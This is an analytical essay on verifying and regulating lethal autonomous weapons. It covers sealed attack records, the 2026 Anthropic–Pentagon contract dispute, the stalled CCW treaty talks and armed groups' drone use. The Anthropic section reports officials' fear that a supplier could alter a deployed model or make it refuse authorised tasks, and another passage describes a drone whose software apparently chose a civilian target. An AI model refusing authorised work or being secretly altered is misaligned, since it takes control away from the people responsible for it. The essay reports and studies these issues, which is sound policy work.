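The state gives a third-party organisation a hash of its firing rules, which works like a sealed copy that no one can read. An enemy who stole all the organisation's hashes would learn nothing about tactics.

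Altmann's 2024 version adds that the organisation could pick attacks to check at random as well as on suspicion. It would ask for the records months after the attack, probably not much more than a year, when they no longer mattered to the fighting. It could also look for signs that no person was in control, such as reactions faster than a human could manage, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could steer. Altmann expects little extra cost, because armies already record their remote-controlled attacks.

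Random checks would be good at catching large-scale cheating. If the organisation examined 5% of attacks, and a check always exposed an illegal one, it would have a 23% chance of catching at least one of five illegal attacks, enough to deter in the example above. If it examined 1%, the chance would exceed 20% only after 23 illegal attacks. A state could still switch to autonomous attacks for a few decisive hours, but if it used hundreds of drones, the chance of discovery would be high.

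| Question | What the sealed records could establish |
|---|---|
| Did the state alter the record later? | Yes, because the hashes would not match |
| Did a command leave the console before the weapon fired? | Yes, if both glass boxes worked and nobody had tampered with them |
| Did the operator have time to judge? | Partly, because the video shows what was on the screen and for how long |
| Was the record genuine when the state made it? | No, because a staged video has a valid hash too |
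| Did the state also use weapons it had not registered? | No |
| Could the weapon have attacked without a command? | No |

The time an operator spends on each approval is worth recording. Sealed records of the approvals could have done much to settle the argument over how carefully Israeli officers checked Lavender's targets.

Jamming causes more trouble because the weapon's box has to receive the console's hash just after the attack, to show that the two were in contact, and many drones lose contact just before they hit. Altmann suggests that a drone which destroys itself should send its information home before the attack, but says the rules for such weapons still need work. Even then, the record would stop when the link did, so a drone that hit the truck its pilot had marked would leave the same record as one that lost the truck behind trees and chose another.

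The scheme also cannot check a firing rule, because it establishes that a person ordered an attack, and an autonomous weapon attacks without an order that a console could record. A state could deposit a hash of the firing rule before a war and reveal the rule afterwards. This would prove that the file had not changed since the deposit, but not that the weapons had run it. It would also reveal a rule that the state's other weapons might still use.

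*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, by Gubrud and Altmann, nevertheless claims that records, inspections and ordinary intelligence together should keep any state from thinking cheating is worth the risk. The delay makes this doubtful. In the year-long war above, a state gains from cheating if its rival takes more than eight months to notice, and the organisation might not even have asked for the records by then. Deterrence would depend on penalties imposed after the war, which the winner may have little reason to fear. Altmann says that possible methods of cheating still need systematic study, and considers lack of political will the main obstacle.

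### Reviews, visits and rules for close encounters

Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their weapons reviews, and most remain secret. A good review may stop a government from fielding a weapon it would regret, but an unpublished one gives the enemy no evidence that the weapon can be trusted. Reviews are also expensive, and Boulanin argues in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that the cost gives states a strong incentive to share information and testing practices. Sharing test methods seems more realistic than sharing results, since two armies could agree on how many trials a target-recognition system needs without revealing where their own systems fail.

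The duty also does not bind every state. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey told the Geneva meeting that it has not joined Additional Protocol I and that each state should conduct legal reviews under its own obligations. It added that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

Russia went further the following week. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control an important means of complying with the law but said that states should decide its specific forms and methods. He also saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national approaches could undermine the law. Leaving the method to each state lets armies suit the supervision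 to the weapon, but if Russia may decide what counts as control over its own drones, its rivals have no common standard for showing that it has broken its word.

*Confidence-building measures*, such as exchanging data or announcing exercises, make a state's conduct easier to predict without limiting its weapons. Altmann proposes that states exchange photographs and measurements of their remotely controlled weapons, accept visits to bases, and let foreign observers watch exercises, as European states have long done for tanks and artillery. Even without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes of attack records. A state accused of a massacre by an autonomous weapon could then release the record of the attack, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it since the hash was deposited.

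Incident agreements set rules for behaviour that the other side can observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and not aim weapons at each other in mock attacks. In 2021 the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles. Two navies could agree that their robot boats will stay two kilometres away from crewed ships. Each could check this by radar without seeing the other's code, and a boat that came closer would have broken the agreement whether its owner, its software or the current caused it. Such agreements can prevent shots that neither side wants, but they do much less once a war has begun and both sides want to shoot.

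### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Checking is only necessary because owners may abandon their limits. A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) left an unusually full record of how a government treated one such limit, although it was a contract clause rather than a firing rule. Anthropic's terms for military users of Claude had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce the clause by technical means or see how the department used the model.

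In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive published the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and even that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". But he said that today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He also said the department had turned down an offer of joint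 research on reliability. Anthropic also objected on principle, telling the court that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values.

The department objected to a supplier having such power. Hegseth wrote on 27 February that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the department to designate the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Under Secretary Emil Michael then argued in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception.

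Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The two sides therefore seem to have disagreed less about whether Claude should fire weapons by itself than about who could forbid it.

Two courts have reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The court also found that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and it found no explanation in the record for why the department's own testing would miss hidden faults. The judge cited an email of 4 March,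 one day after the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" on contract wording. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the government said it had acted because of the refused contract terms, not the company's views.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought them irrelevant under this statute. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government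 had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

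Neither ruling decides whether autonomous weapons are safe or lawful, and even the California judge accepted that the department may choose another supplier. A limit in a supplier's contract therefore lasts only while the customer wants that supplier. The end of Anthropic's clause does not mean that American weapons have lost their firing rules, because the department still has its own directive on human judgment, though it can rewrite that directive.

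The dispute also shows how little outsiders can see of what an army does. Anthropic built the model and had a contract, yet it could not tell how the department used it. A foreign enemy would know far less. The department feared that the model was a "black box" with hidden biases that its supplier had put there. If a government can worry about what is inside a model it has tested and deployed, it can hardly expect a rival to accept assurances about one the rival has never examined.

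### Leaving the landmine ban

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, with effect between December 2025 and February 2026. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) attributes the withdrawals to threats from Russia, which never joined the treaty. In the terms of the game, these states wanted to avoid the 0 that a side gets when it keeps to a limit and its rival does not.

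The five states followed the treaty's rules for leaving. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it has to wait until the fighting ends. Russia could therefore see the change coming, and the five states then had to buy or make mines before they could lay any. Dropping a firing rule would give rivals much less warning, because an army could do it in secret overnight, as easily as researchers turned a helpful robot into a harmful one by changing a line of code.

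The withdrawals are evidence that a ban may not hold once its members feel threatened, since these were democracies that had kept their promise for years. They are weaker evidence that bans are useless, because about 160 states remain in the treaty and the five that left all border Russia or its ally Belarus.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the notice period, but without verification nobody would know whether a state had waited for it to expire.

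### Restraint without inspectors

Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers, even though these bans have no compliance measures. Perhaps armies will also restrain autonomous weapons without outside checks, out of self-interest, because a weapon that fires at the wrong things may hit its owner's troops, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003. Amodei's argument appealed partly to self-interest, and even a general who cares nothing for the law could accept that part.

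This argument can make trust and verification unnecessary. Suppose that accidents with weapons that lack a restrictive rule lower their owner's score by *c*, whatever the rival does. With the original scores, a state that drops its rule gets 4 − *c* if the rival keeps its own and 1 − *c* if the rival doesn't. A state that keeps its rule gets 3 and 0. If *c* is greater than 1, keeping the rule is better in both cases.

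However, self-interest protects only some people. An army that fears for its own soldiers will want rules that stop the weapon from firing near them and shut it down when it gets lost. Rules that spare surrendering enemy soldiers, or civilians on the enemy's side of the front, do nothing to prevent accidents that harm the army's own soldiers. An owner could drop those rules, keep every rule that protects its own side, and still have a reliable weapon.

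The comparison with bullets and lasers also has limits. Armies gave up little when they renounced those weapons, because other weapons could do the same job. Gubrud and Altmann expected some autonomous weapons to have high military value, especially swarms that attack major weapon systems. Jamming has since given armies another reason to want autonomous weapons.

Accidents also become rarer as engineers improve the weapons. Amodei's objection applied to *today's* systems, and he offered to help make them more reliable. If that work succeeds, *c* may fall below 1, and each state will again do better by dropping its rule whatever its rival does. So restraint that rests on poor reliability may hold for some years without inspectors. Those years would be the time to build and test Altmann's glass boxes.

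## What governments have agreed and refused

Governments could also use those years to agree on a treaty. Most of the CCW's 128 member states wanted to start negotiating binding rules at once, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single state could stop them. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members gave themselves two more years to write an "instrument" that may or may not be legally binding.

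### The Red Cross proposal and the case for existing law

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states to start negotiating a new *protocol*, a treaty added to the CCW. Under its proposal, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot predict well enough. They would limit the use of the rest and require that a person be able to intervene.

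The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would add little to existing law, which already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. Its proposed ban on weapons that target people would be new. For example, an army might fence off a strip of the front that no civilian can enter and post a gun there that fires at anyone who crosses, unless the person is wounded or surrendering. If the gun could recognise wounds and surrender, it might well be lawful today, but the ICRC's proposal would still ban it.

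The United States set out the opposing view in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, describes. It made five main points:

- IHL already applies to autonomous weapons.
- Nobody has established that they are indiscriminate by nature or cause excessive injury.
- Autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians.
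- States could adopt non-binding rules sooner, and update them as technology changes.
- A treaty would create separate rules for the states that ratified it.

The United States is right that autonomous weapons are not indiscriminate by nature, as Harpy and Phalanx show. But states can ban a weapon without first proving that it is unlawful. When they banned blinding lasers in 1995, lawyers still disagreed about whether blinding soldiers broke existing law.

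Armies already fight under different treaties, so the worry about separate rules is weak. The United States, for example, has never ratified Additional Protocol I, which binds most of its allies. Non-binding rules are easier to update but also easier to abandon, so a rival has less reason to rely on them.

Existing law also doesn't specify how much control people must keep over a weapon after launching it. A treaty could settle that, but only if it used a more precise term than "appropriate".

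### Where the military powers stand

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the department reissued in January 2023. It does not ban any autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most new ones before formal development starts and again before troops receive them, but the deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

Political pressure now favours building these weapons faster. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promised American dominance in autonomous weapons, and that Hegseth followed it in January 2026 with a plan to speed up military AI. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Senator Mark Kelly introduced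 two bills in June to protect human judgment and accountability, but Congress has not passed them.

Besides saying that existing law is enough, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm, according to the United Nations transcript. Its delegate called the CCW the best place to discuss them and said that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia has a veto in the CCW but would not have one over a treaty that other states negotiated on their own.

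China's position is less clear. At the same meeting it supported "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, but in October it abstained in a vote on a call for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described this as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

The definition China proposed in 2018 explains some of the ambiguity. It covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn in ways exceeding human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban based on this definition and still build every autonomous weapon it has a use for. The broader definition of September 2026, which China accepted, makes it harder to do both.

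Israel voted against the October resolution. It also opposed binding rules in November, according to an NPR report cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The ICRC's proposal would restrict rather than ban Israel's Harpy, because Harpy attacks radars.

Ukraine needs autonomy in its weapons more urgently than almost any other state, yet it appears open to a treaty. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, lists it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine could join and still use terminal guidance, which on the Geneva chair's reading doesn't by itself make a drone autonomous.

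Ukraine also signed a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in February 2026. Capacity reports that only 35 of the 85 states there signed it, and that the United States and China did not.

### What the September report left out

The GGE on LAWS met formally for 30 days over three years before adopting its report in September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement before the text was public (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch and several delegations then described what had changed. The table compares their accounts with the group's December 2025 draft.

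| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the weapon | Identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator | Kept |
| Weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Use prohibited | Restrictions kept |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept, with changes to the wording |
| Scope | International law, "in particular IHL" | IHL only |
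| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Cut |
| Ethical considerations | Commanders should give them "due regard" | Cut |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Absent, but in a later draft | Cut |
| Weapon changing its own mission parameters | States should prevent significant changes | Absent |
| Legal review after modifications | States should carry one out | Absent |

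Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

The references to design and development mattered because engineers help determine what a weapon will attack long before a commander uses it. A rule about use applies to the commander, but he may be unable to correct a bad choice the engineers made.

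The four technical terms entered the text after December. They were still in the draft on 1 September, when Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. According to the chair's summary, the remaining requirement is that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This covers some of what "predictable" and "explainable" meant, but it doesn't require reliability, so an army could meet it with a weapon that it knows attacks the wrong vehicle one time in ten.

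The last two rows of the table bear most directly on trust between enemies. The December draft called for states to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during a mission, and to review any modification that significantly affected how the weapon selects and attacks targets. France listed both subjects among the missing elements, and the United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications. A state could therefore follow the whole report and still load a looser firing rule without a new review, unless Article 36 or its own regulations required one.

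The group's text also lost a clause telling states to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair explained on 3 September that he had deleted it and left the subject for possible negotiations, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of weapons reaching the wrong hands.

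The placement of the word "human" may also matter. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". After the report's adoption, the chair and the American delegate spoke of "control and human judgment". If the report uses that phrase, a government could argue that a person must make the judgment but software may exercise the control. France and Italy described the control as human, so they would presumably reject that reading.

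### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Human Rights Watch notes that 70 of them belong to the CCW and make up 55% of its members. On 22 October, 50 states asked for a strict timetable. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, describes their plan for three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The United States wanted five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

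The Review Conference opened on 16 November and stalled that morning. Russia blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. No other state backed the objection, according to a DPA report cited by IBTimes UK. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

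The most detailed account of the following days comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a group that advocates new treaties, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. In his account, the proposed task shrank as follows:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish in one year.
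2. By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what that was.
4. Overnight, this became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then lost the presumption.
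5. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to the words cut in the final step. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

States gave the expert group two years. According to Anews, the group will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that campaigners called the mandate "watered-down".

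Nakamitsu has a point, because the group's task has changed. Its previous mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and it now has to write the instrument itself. But both mandates require consensus, so Russia or the United States can still veto a binding protocol in 2028, just as either could have vetoed a mandate to negotiate one. The new wording makes little difference to what states can achieve if they all want a treaty, and no wording would have produced one without their agreement.

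Accounts differ on how much of the blame the United States deserves. Løvold says that both Russia and the United States got what they wanted. Antena 3 reports that diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise. Both accounts can be true. The American delegates could help find wording that everyone would accept because their government had never wanted a binding treaty, and the outcome did not commit it to one.

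### Where France and Germany stood

Press reports contradict each other about the positions of France and Germany. Antena 3 lists them with Britain, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among the countries that opposed a new binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement. But Bot Mutiny's summary lists both among the 50 states that asked for a strict negotiating mandate in October, as does IBTimes UK, citing NPR.

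France's own statement fits the October list better. Its delegate told the September meeting that the new mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument". He added that France knew others disagreed and would work towards a mandate everyone could accept. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, written before the conference ended, reports that France was seeking support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures.

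France therefore seems to have wanted negotiations but been flexible about how much of the result would be binding. A reporter could mistake that for opposition. The Antena 3 article also appears to contradict itself, since it says that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were open to one. Germany probably held a similar position to France, though the evidence is thinner, mainly its place on the October list. Britain, by contrast, did not join the October call.

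### Trump and Xi on human control

On 19 November, while diplomats were arguing in Geneva, President Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview, he put it more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

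The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua did not present this as a joint commitment. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd, and the White House did not answer a request for more detail.

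Bessent's two versions would have very different effects. If people had to take part in every military decision that AI makes, neither country could use a weapon that picks its own targets. Both countries could use as many of these weapons as they liked if people only had to take part in launching a major operation, because a president who ordered an invasion would meet that condition even if ten thousand drones then chose what to attack. Neither leader has published a text showing which version they meant.

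In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is narrow, covering one type of weapon and one decision, so each government at least knows what it has promised.

American diplomats mentioned the Trump–Xi talks in Geneva that week, Antena 3 reports, but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

### A treaty outside the CCW

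A large majority of states at the UN want binding rules on autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. Five voted against it (the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea), and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

The vote took place in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. The full General Assembly votes on the committee's texts later, and in 2025 it did so on 1 December. The 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, only asked CCW members to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text is stronger, but resolutions of this kind do not oblige anyone to act.

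The General Assembly can open treaty negotiations by majority vote. A government could also invite willing states to negotiate on their own, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area (Fortune, 2021). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told The Guardian that states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in 15 months.

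Discussion expanded beyond Geneva to New York in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes regional meetings in Latin America and Africa that called for regulation.

Some states that want binding rules also want to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned that moving the talks could deepen divisions. India and South Korea also opposed splitting them among several forums. All three spoke before the November conference failed to agree on negotiations, so some may have changed their minds since.

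Governments can choose a weak text that Russia might join or a stronger one that it certainly would not, at least at first. The CCW's record gives little reason to wait. Its members have banned no new type of weapon since 1995, though they agreed in 2003 on rules for clearing up unexploded munitions.

### What earlier bans achieved

Three earlier bans give some idea of what a treaty on autonomous weapons could do.

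| Ban | Forum | Major military powers | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | CCW | The United States, Russia and China joined | No confirmed use in war of a laser designed to blind |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Talks led by Canada | The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out | Members destroyed more than 55 million mines, but Russia has used mines widely in Ukraine |
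| Cluster munitions (2008) | Talks led by Norway | The United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed out | Members destroyed nearly 1.5 million munitions, but Russia and Ukraine have both used them |

The laser ban has the best record, but it was the easiest to keep. States agreed on it before armies had bought the weapons in large numbers, and it covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could be similarly narrow, and would not cover missile defences. But it would come at a later stage than the laser ban did, now that jamming has made such weapons attractive.

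The landmine treaty shows that a ban can influence states that never join, though outsiders seem to respect such bans mostly when they can do without the weapon. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and only about a dozen still do or reserve the right to. Legal trade has almost stopped. The United States never joined the treaty but used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991. In November 2024, however, it sent some to Ukraine, and it had sent cluster munitions the year before. Members can also leave a ban, as Lithuania did with the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

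Members also benefit from complying, even if their enemies do not join. A state that destroys its mines will not leave them in its own fields after a war, and no one can steal or sell them. If large arms exporters such as France and Germany renounced autonomous weapons that target people, fewer governments could buy them.

The landmine ban worked partly by cutting the supply of mines and shaming those who used them, and both methods would be weaker against autonomous weapons. Closing a mine factory reduces supply, but the cameras and chips in an autonomous drone are also used in civilian products, and an army can copy the software for free. Public shame requires evidence, which a mine provides because whoever digs it up has proof that an army laid it. The wreck of a drone seldom shows whether a person or the software chose the target, which is why the Kargu-2's role in Libya is still uncertain.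 Without that evidence, an outsider could break the norm for years and deny it.

States that border Russia would have the most to lose from a treaty that Russia refused to join, and several of them have already left the landmine ban for that reason. The ICRC's proposal would restrict them less than a ban on all autonomous weapons, because they could still use such weapons against tanks, radars and missiles, which a defender needs to stop first. They would need another way to stop infantry.

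## Armed groups and states with weak restraints

Armed groups took no part in the Geneva talks, and they cannot join a treaty as states do. Many already have armed drones. ACLED records political violence worldwide, and its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 insurgent groups, militias, gangs and cartels that had used drones in attacks over the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The count includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target, so it does not measure how many groups use autonomous weapons.

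### Why drones spread so easily

No part of an autonomous drone is as scarce or as closely watched as the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. Farmers, film crews and engineers buy the same airframes, cameras and computers, and anyone can copy the software. To build a nuclear weapon, a group would need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a few states can make, in plants that are hard to hide. Chemical weapons are easier to make, but inspectors visit the chemical industry under a treaty that nearly every state has joined, and governments watch sales of the main ingredients.

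Armed groups get their drones mainly from commercial sellers, according to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024). *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traced the group's purchases of drones and parts to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries.

Shops also sell the small computers that can run recognition software. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer sold for robots, in the wreckage. Russian operators had sent the drone to the station, and its software appears to have picked the propane tanks there as the target. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully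 autonomous drones* (2026) reports that Russia's V2U drone also carries a small Nvidia computer, and that variants Ukrainian analysts recovered in late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator.

Russia also has engineers to train the software and thousands of flights on which to test it, which few armed groups could match. But some groups would need less engineering than a lawful army. Much of the difficulty in writing a firing rule is in sparing people, which requires telling a fighter from a farmer, for instance. A group willing to kill anyone in a crowd can skip that work. WGCU describes the fear that someone could program a swarm to kill everyone wearing a red sweater or speaking a certain language.

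State sponsors speed up the spread of drones among armed groups. Hezbollah and Hamas had outside support when they pioneered drone use by such groups, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon*. Groups also teach each other. ADF Magazine reports that al-Shabaab and Islamic State's branch in Somalia are working with the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, to develop drones. In West Africa, a new technique has passed from one group to another in as little as two months, according to *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026).

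Armed groups can also capture military equipment that states have bought. In April 2026, two groups fighting Mali's government temporarily seized an intact control station for the country's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drones. However, the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism found in 2024 that many groups could not obtain advanced military systems, and it treated AI as a danger that would arise if these groups acquired the technology.

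### The record from Mosul to Michoacán

Drone attacks have been counted in several conflicts. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) covers Myanmar, Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) covers Mexico, and the defence website War on the Rocks covers the Houthis. Crissy's *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (2026) gives the number that Hezbollah claims. The totals are not comparable because counting methods differ. ACLED, for example, treats several strikes on one place in a day as a single event.

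| Armed groups | Attacks | How the drones reached their targets |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria | 60 to more than 100 a month in spring 2017 | Piloted |
| Houthis, Yemen | 115, April 2018 to October 2019 | Probably preset routes for the longer flights |
| Hezbollah, Lebanon | More than 70 claimed, March to August 2026 | Piloted, mainly through a cable |
| Four groups in the Sahel and around Lake Chad | 245, September 2023 to July 2026 | Piloted, as far as the evidence shows |
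| Resistance groups, Myanmar | More than 2,100, December 2021 to May 2025 | Mostly piloted |
| Cartels and other criminal groups, Mexico | 221, 2021 to 2025 | Piloted, as far as the evidence shows |

None of these records includes a confirmed attack by a drone that chose its own target. Such attacks could have happened without being confirmed, because wreckage seldom shows whether the drone or its operator chose the target, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya.

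**Islamic State** first killed with a drone in October 2016, when a booby-trapped one exploded as two Kurdish soldiers examined it. The group then modified commercial quadcopters to drop small munitions. According to an American general, 70 drones nearly halted the Iraqi army's attack on Mosul on one day in early 2017. The drones did not kill large numbers of people, and by September 2017 observers reported only seven sightings in a month.

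The Houthis aimed 62 of their 115 drone attacks at civilian airports or critical infrastructure and 27 at military bases or troops. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* recounts that in January 2022 they claimed an attack on Abu Dhabi's airport with ballistic missiles and Sammad-3 drones. Drones of this kind generally fly to coordinates that someone enters before launch. A drone guided this way doesn't choose its target and can't detect that a passenger aircraft has parked where it is about to hit.

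**Hezbollah** used fibre-optic drones as its main weapon against Israeli troops in southern Lebanon in 2026. Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann (2026) report in *Hezbollah deploys a potent new weapon designed to evade Israeli detection* that the cable can stretch 15 kilometres or more. After one drone killed a 19-year-old sergeant, Hezbollah sent more at the helicopter that came for the wounded. A person steered these drones, so the choice to attack the helicopter was made by a human. The cable already gives Hezbollah the resistance to jamming that armies seek from autonomy, so the group has less reason to let software choose targets.

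**In the Sahel**, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the most advanced group is the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), which fights for independence in northern Mali. On 11 March 2026 it flew about 25 drones at a military camp in Gao. The attack needed 18 pilots. Lyammouri and Milnes call it a swarm, but they use that word for any large coordinated launch. Satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage. The FLA's videos of other attacks show operators adjusting their lock on targets running for cover, so a person picks the target even if software helps to follow it.

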